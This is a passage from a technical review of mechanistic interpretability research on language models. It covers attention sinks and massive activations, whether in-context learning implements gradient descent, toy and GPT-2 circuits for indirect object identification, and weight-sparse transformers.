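The theory also allows perfect solutions without a sink, in which $\beta$ exactly cancels the contribution of the ordinary characters. But the proof assumes that every context contains the same number of each character. When the counts vary, no fixed $\beta$ can cancel that contribution in every context, which is probably why the trained models have a large $\alpha$. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a stronger result for a similar trigger task. As the error of a one-layer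 softmax model approaches zero, the model must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at every non-trigger position. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the same task without a sink.

Massive activations need more depth. Guo and colleagues saw none in models with one or two layers, but saw them with three. They suggest that the gradient on the start token's residual vector shrinks as the vector grows, because each layer normalises its input. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales small gradients into steps of roughly constant size, so the vector keeps growing at a steady rate.

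### What Guo and colleagues checked in pretrained models

They took their predictions to Llama 2 7B and to OLMo 7B, whose developers have published snapshots from its training.

| Prediction | Toy model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| A head is active on some inputs and dormant on others | Confirmed | Confirmed for a few heads in Llama 2 7B |
| The sink's attention score grows logarithmically | Proved in part, and observed | Inconclusive in OLMo |
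| The sink's value vector shrinks | Proved in part, and observed | Observed in OLMo |
| Other tokens give the sink nearly equal scores | Proved as a stable state, and observed | Observed in OLMo |
| The sink's residual vector grows linearly | Observed, not proved | Observed in OLMo |
| ReLU instead of softmax removes all three oddities | Confirmed | Not tested |
| Plain gradient descent instead of Adam removes massive activations but leaves sinks | Confirmed with three layers | Not tested |

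Their clearest example of an active-dormant head is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, which is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on code from GitHub. Zeroing it raises the loss substantially on code but hardly at all on Wikipedia, so a scan that used only prose could misclassify it. They also show a head with the opposite pattern and another that switches without any clear link to the type of text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that they intervened on only three heads, and proposes zeroing all the dormant heads at once.

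A single character activates the head in the toy model, whereas the Llama head responds to a whole type of text. Barbero and colleagues describe a closer match, a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, which has the smallest value vector. They call it a real-world example of the Bigram-Backcopy task, though their evidence shows where the head attends and how large the value vectors are, not that the head copies anything.

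A test in Mistral 7B supports the assumption that a dormant head would do harm if it attended to ordinary tokens instead of the sink. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that, at the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens harms performance more than zeroing the head.

To find the order of events in training, Guo and colleagues tracked layer 24 of OLMo over 449,000 steps, using one short passage ("Summer is warm. Winter is cold.") and 128 Wikipedia excerpts of eight tokens each. On the short passage, the first token and the full stop soon received 90–100% of the attention. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their value vectors shrank while the score for the first token rose. This is consistent with mutual reinforcement, but the evidence is only correlational because the researchers didn't intervene in OLMo's training.

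The toy model also evidently misses much of what position contributes in large models. When it was trained without a start token, the first character did not become a sink, and triggers and delimiters seemed to take over the role. OLMo has no start token either, yet its first token is almost always a sink, even after the words are shuffled. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that in seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produces massive activations when placed first. The paper attributes this to the first token attending only to itself, which means attention applies the same linear map to it in every text.

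Gu and colleagues ran the closest test of the softmax prediction in language models. They found that replacing softmax with a sigmoid, whose weights needn't add up to 1, prevented sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. The optimiser prediction has less support. Sun and colleagues varied one setting of AdamW, a version of Adam, in 7-billion-parameter models and found massive activations each time, but this experiment didn't compare AdamW with plain gradient descent.

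### Sinks without massive activations

In a three-layer toy model, zeroing the first layer removed both the massive activations and the sink in the next layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that massive activations, rather than softmax, likewise cause sinks in language models, because the sinks appear in the layers that follow the activations. This order fits the results in "Transient Reserves", where massive activations precede the sink by two layers in GPT-2 and by one in Pythia, and coincide with it in Llama.

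Attention sinks can form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens with different kinds of normalisation. One variant cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, but the share of sink heads only fell from 46% to 42%, and the model predicted text slightly better. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another experiment, in which weakening the gradients to the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks. Guo and colleagues also saw sinks in the first attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs before the two MLPs that produce that model's massive activations. Massive activations therefore seem to be one way of building a sink, and the toy ablation shows only that a network that uses them comes to depend on them.

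Sun and colleagues found that the size of each head matters more. Increasing it from 8 to 128 dimensions raised the share of sink heads from 4% to 46%, which the Bigram-Backcopy account does not predict. The share may rise because a larger space makes it easier to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues ask what purpose sinks serve across a whole network. Each attention layer mixes information between positions. After many layers, or over a long context, the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. They therefore expected more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts.

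The Llama 3.1 figures are consistent with this, though those models differ in more than size. Barbero and colleagues' context-length experiment is better controlled. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens and varied only the context length. Sinks were nearly absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, and the models had similar validation losses.

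They also gave Gemma 7B a prompt with one word changed, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the network without the start token. This is weaker evidence, because removing the start token can break a model that always had one in training. Removing it from one of their own small models raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

This explanation mostly complements the one from the toy model. In both, a head attends to the sink as a way to do nothing. But the toy model forms a sink with a single attention layer, so it has no repeated mixing to prevent. Preventing over-mixing therefore can't be the only cause of sinks, although it may explain why large models have so many dormant heads.

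### Gated attention as a test

If heads use sinks to do nothing, they should stop needing them once they have another way to switch off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the residual stream at the current position. They trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens:

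| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation (average over layers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, ignoring the input | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row is the most informative, because its gate also depends on the current token but can't close, and the sink hardly changes. A gate on the value vectors can close, but it depends on the token being attended to rather than the current token, so it can't switch a head off for one position and leave it on for the next. Sun and colleagues likewise found that gates computed from the current hidden state removed sinks when each head had its own gate, while gates based only on position or token identity did not.

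These results are good evidence that sinks serve as an off switch in large models, as they do in the toy model. They don't confirm that sinks develop the same way in both. Barbero and colleagues' explanation could also account for the results, because a closed gate stops a head from mixing positions. However, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens, against 31.7 for the ungated one, which counts against Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts.

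*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers another account of training. Because so many later positions attend to the first token, its value vector receives an unusually concentrated gradient, which may produce massive activations. A gate reduces each position's contribution to that gradient. In Pythia-410M, gating reduced the measure of this concentration from 25.4 to 5.7 and average attention to the sink from 0.084 to 0.013. Mutual reinforcement would also stop if heads could close a gate instead of using a sink, so the success of gating doesn't show which account is correct.

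## In-context regression: does the small-model mechanism appear in language models?

Induction heads and function-vector heads are two proposed explanations of how a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. A third is that the model runs a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, during a single pass through its layers. There is good evidence for this in small transformers trained on linear regression, but very little in language models.

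### The regression task

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to infer a hidden linear function. For each prompt, they drew a random weight vector $w$ and random inputs $x_i$ in 20 dimensions, and computed $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The network received the $(x_i, y_i)$ pairs one after another, followed by a new input $x_q$, and had to output $w \cdot x_q$. It used a small GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, but was not trained on any text.

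Twenty examples are just enough to determine $w$. With that many, the network's squared error, divided by the number of dimensions, was 0.02, and with 40 it was 0.0006. Memorizing weight vectors from training can't explain errors this low. The network was trained on about 32 million weight vectors, and using the best of them for each new prompt would still give an error of around 0.2, so the network must compute something like $w$ from the examples.

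### One gradient step as an attention head

Gradient descent improves a guess by moving it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, the gradient is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. At $w = 0$ this equals $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w \cdot x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

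An attention head can compute the second sum. Suppose each token holds a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ and the last token holds $(x_q, 0)$. The QK circuit takes the dot product of $x_i$ and $x_q$, and the OV circuit reads $y_i$ and writes $\eta y_i$ into the last token's empty slot. The head differs from a normal one only in having no softmax, which makes its attention linear.

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit $y = 2x$, with the query 3 and $\eta = 0.2$. The gradient step gives $w = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, which predicts 6. The head's attention scores are 3 and 6, so it outputs $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$.

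The answer is exact only because this $\eta$ happens to suit these examples. If the second example were (3, 6), the same head would arrive at $w = 4$ and predict 12. With a single step and a fixed $\eta$, the best the head can do is use the value that works best on average. Softmax would also change the result, because its weights add up to 1. A softmax head that copied the $y$ values unchanged would output a weighted average of 2 and 4 (about 3.9 here) and could never reach 6.

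### What training finds

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, asked whether training produces this head. They trained a single linear attention layer on ten-dimensional regression and compared it with hand-constructed weights that used the best $\eta$. On 10,000 new tasks, the two models had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Both models also failed in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

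The comparison of weights is more convincing. Von Oswald and colleagues corrected for a rescaling that doesn't affect the layer's output, then averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as both originals, which we wouldn't expect if the two originals worked differently.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) also proved, in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, that a single linear attention layer can't do better than one gradient step. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that the optimal layer performs a preconditioned step, which also multiplies the gradient by a matrix suited to the inputs. So the mechanism is possible, optimal and learned in a single linear layer, but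 such a layer can compute little else, and a network with more freedom might learn something different.

Von Oswald and colleagues relaxed some of their assumptions. When they put $x$ and $y$ in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to combine each pair in its first layer, much as the previous-token head supplies the information an induction head uses. Its loss then matched that of one gradient step, not two. This worked only with softmax in the first layer.

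Deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their predictions matched those of GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for their varying more in some directions than in others. With five layers, the match required ten fitted parameters, and averaging the weights now raised the loss even after the simple rescaling, so the evidence for the five-layer network is mostly about its behaviour. Adding softmax and normalisation, as in a standard transformer, made the match worse.

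Von Oswald and colleagues called their trained networks mesa-optimisers, meaning learned networks that themselves run an optimisation. They suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of this learning.

### Other algorithms in deeper toys

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, used standard transformers with softmax and MLPs. They proved that such networks can carry out gradient descent and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They then trained networks of different depths and checked which textbook method best predicted the outputs:

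| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the fit was poor |
| 2–4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

When the $y$ values were noisy, large networks behaved like ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise. Both depth and data therefore affect which algorithm matches a network's behavior, even within this one task.

Many methods arrive at the least-squares solution, so comparing final answers can't reveal how a deep network reached them. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained probes on the hidden states. The sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ became readable around layer 7 and $w$ around layer 12, the order in which one would compute them. But the probes show only that the information is present, and the network encoded it in a more complicated form than the hand-made constructions do.

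Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared how quickly predictions improve from layer to layer. They trained a new readout for each layer of a 12-layer network and treated the readouts' predictions as successive guesses. The main alternative to gradient descent they considered was Iterative Newton, a second-order method, meaning it uses the curvature of the error as well as its gradient.

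The two-example problem shows how much this matters. Least squares gives $w = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = 10/5$. Iterative Newton approximates $1/5$ by repeatedly replacing $M$ with $2M - 5M^2$, and sets $w = 10M$. If $M$ starts at 0.1 and gradient descent uses $\eta = 0.1$, the guesses for $w$ are:

| Guess | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.9375 |
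| Iterative Newton | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the relative error at each step, while Newton's method squares it. In Fu and colleagues' network, each layer from the third to the ninth made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The network also worked when the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps on that problem.

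Another second-order method fitted as well, so Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network runs Newton's method specifically. They proved that a transformer can perform one Newton iteration per layer, but the trained network progressed three times as fast, so it apparently doesn't use their construction. They also note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that can reach similar speeds. Plain gradient descent, at one step per layer, doesn't describe these deeper networks, so the disagreement is partly about how far one can modify gradient descent and still call it that.

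### What a language model lacks

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights implement gradient descent from the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Constructing the weights by hand supports only the first claim. Von Oswald and colleagues also showed that training can produce the construction, but they trained on the regression task itself rather than on ordinary text.

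| Simplification in the toy | What it makes possible | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | The head can output a sum of any size | Softmax turns the sum into a weighted average |
| Numerical vectors, with $x$ and $y$ in one token | A single dot product compares two inputs | Each example is text, often spread over several tokens |
| Training on regression prompts | Learning to do regression is the way to lower the loss | Training rewards predicting the next token of varied text |

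The first two simplifications are easier to drop. Softmax networks also learn regression, though they match gradient descent less closely, and an extra layer can pair up the tokens. The training task matters more, because researchers trained all of these small networks on the same kind of problem they later tested them on.

This also changes the role of the examples. As *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, a network trained only on linear functions is already limited to linear answers and needs the examples only to determine the coefficients. A language model first has to identify the task, which it may already have learned to do in training. For example, its training data includes plenty of French, so a prompt with three French words and their English translations may serve only to identify the task as translation.

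Some of Shen and colleagues' other objections are weaker. They calculate that the construction would leave over 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices at zero, and they show that LLaMA 7B's matrices are far denser. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only the products of certain matrices need to match the construction, so dense matrices could perform the same computation. GPT-J's weights also kept changing during training while its in-context ability stayed about the same, but this proves little for the same reason.

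### Tests on LLaMA

Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA 7B. The order of the examples does not affect the sum in the one-step construction or ordinary gradient descent on a batch, but it did affect LLaMA's predictions. When the researchers gave the model eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning, even with fine-tuning methods that process examples one at a time.

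This rules out an exact match with any algorithm that ignores order, but not an approximate match. In a language model, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a network with several layers processes the first example without information from the later ones. A stack of gradient-like layers could therefore also be sensitive to order.

Another experiment compared giving LLaMA one to eight examples in its prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples and then giving it the question alone. Fine-tuning changed either the whole model or just the value matrix of one layer. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting was also usually more accurate. On news classification, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

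These results count against Dai and colleagues' 2023 proposal that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the model. They are less informative about the mechanism in the toy model, where gradient descent updates a small linear model held in the activations and the transformer's own weights don't change. Shen and colleagues tried single value matrices as stand-ins for this inner model, but acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possibilities. They also found little overlap between most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time, so two runs of gradient descent often don't match each other by that measure.

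Shen and colleagues themselves conclude only that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

### Context as a change of weights

A newer defence replaces the regression construction with a general identity. According to *Learning without training* (2025), a transformer block responds to a prompt as if the context had changed the weights of its MLP. Let $W$ be the MLP's first weight matrix, $a$ the vector that reaches it when the model sees only the query, and $a_C$ the vector that reaches it when the context is there too. Then

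$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^T}{\lVert a \rVert^2} \quad\text{gives}\quad (W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$$

The model never computes $\Delta W$, but adding it to $W$ would have the same effect on the MLP as the context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the original analysis, which covered only the last token and the first block, and tests the result on a five-layer regression transformer. It leaves models trained on language for later work. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the analysis to the Llama and Gemma architectures and shows that one can write the updates as gradient descent steps on a particular loss.

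The identity holds for real language models, but it holds equally for a network with random weights or a prompt that contains nothing to learn, so it isn't evidence that training produced a learning algorithm. Calling the update gradient descent adds little, because any change $\Delta W$ is a gradient step on the loss $-\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W^T W)$. The description is informative only if the loss measures errors on the examples in the prompt. The update also differs between tokens, whereas regression by gradient descent produces a single $w$ that works for every new input.

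Researchers have also given language models the toy model's regression task. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) compares the errors of TinyLlama-1.1B on random linear functions with those of one gradient step and GD++. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) writes up to 49 pairs of numbers into a text prompt and asks the model for the next value. Such comparisons can rule out an algorithm, but similar errors don't establish that the model uses it, as the deeper toy models showed. A causal test would patch the activations that seem to hold $w$ from one prompt into another and check whether the model applies the first prompt's function to every new input.

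## Indirect object identification: comparing a toy circuit with GPT-2's

In 2022, researchers explained in detail how GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification, a simple language task, three years before anyone analysed a toy version. We can therefore check whether studying the toy first would have led researchers to the right mechanism, and for the most part it wouldn't have.

### The task and the 26 heads

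In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to finish a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small does this. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. This measure is lenient because it compares only two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy, presumably because it counts an answer as right only if the name is the model's top prediction.

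Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. This is a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes to a chosen destination while holding the other heads fixed. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", with the help of previous-token heads. Both write information about where the first "John" stood.
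2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy that information to the end of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the last word, use this information to avoid both Johns. They attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position, but the position matters more. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing the name with a random one reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the name but changing the position signal to Mary's position reduced it to −0.99, which means the model preferred John.

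The induction heads don't do their usual copying in this task. Two of them pass the standard tests on random tokens, so a scan using those tests would find them but wouldn't show what they contribute here.

The full circuit has three duplicate-token heads, two previous-token heads, four induction heads, four S-inhibition heads and three name movers, plus ten heads that complicate the explanation. It also depends on the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left in place and didn't explain. Removing any one of the MLPs after the first did little harm, but removing all of those MLPs made the model unable to do the task.

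### Negative and backup heads

Two of the remaining ten heads are negative name movers, which attend to "Mary" as name movers do but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions and so limit the loss when the model is wrong.

The researchers found the other eight when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup name movers now supplied much of the answer, and the negative heads suppressed it less. One negative head even began to push the output towards "Mary".

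Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of the change in the negative heads. These heads suppress a name that earlier heads have already predicted, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. The backup heads don't seem to depend on the same signal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between attention layers in another language model as it recalled facts.

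*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that other heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference and other heads respond by subtracting 2. Removing the name mover then lowers the logit difference by only 1, even though no other head has taken over its function. On this account, some of what looks like repair is due to the other heads no longer subtracting.

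When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. A simpler version without the negative and backup heads came even closer, so a close match doesn't show that a circuit is complete. For a stricter test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the logit differences. With the most damaging sets of heads they found, the two differed by 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference, so the model must have other ways of doing the task. These figures also come from only 15 sentence templates, and changing the prompts can change the circuit.

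The main steps did yield a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model wrongly preferred John from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding another mention of John instead lowered it to 0.4%.

### A toy with two heads

Nanda proposed training a tiny attention-only model on a simplified version of the task and comparing its algorithm with GPT-2's, to check how well toy models represent real networks. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reports a study of this kind. Each input has a start marker, three names and an end marker, and the model has to output the name that appears once. For "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary".

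Six names allow only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that a model fits its training data but doesn't show whether it can handle new sequences.

A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%. A one-layer model with two heads reached 100%, without MLPs or normalisation and with a residual stream of only eight dimensions.

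A little algebra shows why one head isn't enough, at least if it treats all the names alike. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be the attention that the end marker pays to the three names, and suppose that the head copies what it attends to. On "A B B", A gets a boost of $a_1$ and B gets $a_2 + a_3$. On "A B A", B gets $a_2$ and A gets $a_1 + a_3$. To answer both correctly, the head needs

$$a_1 > a_2 + a_3 \quad\text{and}\quad a_2 > a_1 + a_3$$

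Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 2a_3$, which is impossible because attention can't be negative. If the head lowered the logits of the names it attended to, names that aren't in the prompt would have higher logits. A second head solves the problem because one head can raise the logits of the first two names while the other lowers the logit of the third.

Adhikari describes the trained network in similar terms. The first head's output points mostly along the sum of the correct and incorrect names, and the second head's output mostly along their difference. Adding the two cancels the incorrect name:

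$$(\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}) + (\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}) = 2 \times \text{correct}$$

The division isn't perfectly clean, since the second head also writes partly along the sum.

It is less clear how the second head computes the difference. According to Adhikari, it attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two differs from the third. The head can't do this on individual prompts, because in a one-layer model the third name can't change the ratio of attention between the first two.

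The pattern probably comes from averaging over pairs of names. For example, the head might give some names much higher attention scores than others, and the third position much higher scores than the first two. On "A B B", it would attend to the first position if A scored higher and to the third if B did, so each position would get half the attention on average. On "A B A", it would attend to the second position if B scored higher and to the third if A did. These averages match what Adhikari reports, but they don't show what the head does with each pair of names, so the explanation of even this tiny network is incomplete.

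A two-layer model with one head per layer performed about as well but worked differently. Its first head gathers information at the third name's position, and its second head reads it from there. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values reduced accuracy by 93%. This mechanism is closer to GPT-2's, in which later heads also read information that earlier heads left at the repeated name.

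### Why the circuits differ

| | Two-head toy | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 layer, 2 heads | 12 layers, 144 heads, 26 of them in the circuit |
| Training data | 60 short sequences of names | Ordinary text |
| Effect of the repeated name | A head lowers its logit | Name movers attend to it less |
| Source of the answer | The sum of two heads' outputs | Mainly heads that attend to the right name and copy it |
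| MLPs | None | Needed, but unexplained |

The toy circuit would have led a researcher to look for a head that subtracts the repeated name. In GPT-2 Small, the heads that most obviously subtract a name are the negative name movers, which subtract the correct name.

Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be overly complex because those models have to learn many tasks at once. But the study never varied the number of tasks, so it doesn't test this explanation. The toy task is also much easier than the original. GPT-2 has to find names among other words, at positions that vary between sentences, and predict that the next word should be a name. In the toy data, the third name is always the repeated one, so a model can subtract it without detecting the repetition.

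Nanda had warned about trivial solutions. He suggested about half the prompts should contain three different names, with one chosen at random as the answer. Always subtracting the third name would fail on those prompts, but Adhikari's data doesn't include any.

The toy model seems to rely on the fixed layout. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without positional information, its accuracy was only about 70%. If a model can't use position to identify the repeated name, it has to compare earlier tokens with each other. A one-layer model has no direct way to do this, just as it can't perform induction. Harder versions of the task could therefore require a circuit with several steps, even in a model that learns only this task.

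The easier task is therefore the better-supported explanation, though training on many tasks may also contribute. One could test the two explanations by training the same small architecture on varied sentence layouts and, separately, on the original layout plus several unrelated tasks, then comparing how the circuits grow. Adhikari acknowledges that the study doesn't establish how complex the sentences must be before the two-head solution stops working.

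### A small model trained on text and code

Two researchers whom Nanda supervised found a useful intermediate case in one of his small language models. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, like a larger version of Adhikari's toy models, but Nanda trained it on ordinary text and Python code.

Their task involves docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. Suppose a function takes the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and its docstring has already described `load` and `size`. The next argument to describe is `files`, and the model predicts such names correctly about 75% of the time. It does so by several steps:

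1. In the function's definition, previous-token heads carry information about `size` forward to the position of `files`.
2. In the docstring, an induction head finds the last argument described, `size`, and copies information about it to the end of the prompt.
3. Two argument-mover heads use the match between these to attend to `files` in the definition, and they copy it to the output.

The argument movers resemble GPT-2's name movers, so the copying motif appears in both models. One head acts roughly as a previous-token head in the definition and as an induction head in the docstring, so a label based on either context alone would be incomplete.

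The researchers also made a harder version of the prompts, with extra arguments that prevent the model from solving them by counting lines. The full model got 56% of these right, against 17% by chance, and a circuit of eight heads got 42%. Adding three more heads brought the circuit to 58%, slightly better than the full model, because some of the model's other heads lower its accuracy.

A small attention-only network can therefore learn a circuit with several steps, and size alone doesn't explain why Adhikari's toy is so simple. The researchers were fairly sure that the model uses both line-counting and argument-matching to some degree, though either should be enough. This fits the idea that broad training produces more mechanisms than a task needs. But the docstring task is harder than the toy version of IOI, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

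### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium

The GPT-2 Small circuit was also a good guide to a larger model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same types of heads doing IOI in GPT-2 Medium. They then tested whether the circuit also helps with a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt gives one worked example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour.

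GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Duplicate-token and induction heads again detect the repeated word, here "pencil", and mover heads again copy the answer. The main difference is in the middle of the circuit, where inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name in IOI, while "content gatherer" heads supply the movers with information about which object the question is about in Colored Objects.

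The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all three colours and so gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the movers should choose better if the inhibition heads attended only to the wrong colours. They forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover to do this and left the rest of the model to run as usual:

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
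|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so this isn't a practical repair. The gain from the negative mover is unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads are the real test because they work mainly through other heads. As the IOI circuit predicts, the movers paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer.

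Other tasks overlap less. Only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for choosing a later year were also in the IOI circuit, and 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming capital cities were shared with both IOI and Colored Objects. The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects also shrank in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in XL, five of the top IOI heads still played the same roles in Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover. This fits the weak form of universality. Other researchers have looked for these roles in different models with about a billion parameters.

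The details also differ between GPT-2 Small and Medium. Medium's negative mover head attends to the second "John" and lowers John's logit instead of Mary's. It has the largest direct effect of any head on the IOI answer. This head closely resembles the subtracting head a researcher would have expected from the toy model, though Medium also uses inhibition heads and ordinary mover heads.

Merullo and colleagues' success supports starting with a smaller model, but GPT-2 Small is a pretrained language model from the same family as GPT-2 Medium, not a toy trained on one task. Adhikari's toy model shows that one layer and two heads are enough for a version of IOI with a fixed layout, and it suggests a kind of head to look for. It can't show which of the possible solutions a pretrained model has learned, and the two GPT-2 models differ even in what their negative heads do.

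## Weight-sparse transformers: linking a readable model to an ordinary one

Adhikari's two-head network is easy to read because its task is so narrow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the network instead of the task. The OpenAI team trained transformers to predict many kinds of Python code but allowed them very few connections. They also tried to link a sparse model to an ordinary "dense" one, in which nearly every weight is nonzero, so that they could test findings from the first in the second.

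### Training with most weights at zero

After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it grows large enough. The researchers also set about three-quarters of the activations to zero.

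A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many dimensions of the residual stream, so the model has less opportunity for superposition. The method also lets researchers widen a model without adding nonzero weights, in which case doubling the number of neurons halves the average number of connections per neuron.

### Pruning out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task.

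The circuits in weight-sparse transformers are much finer-grained than the IOI circuit, whose units are whole attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single channel (one dimension) of a head's query, key or value, or one residual stream channel that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. One neuron that reads one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

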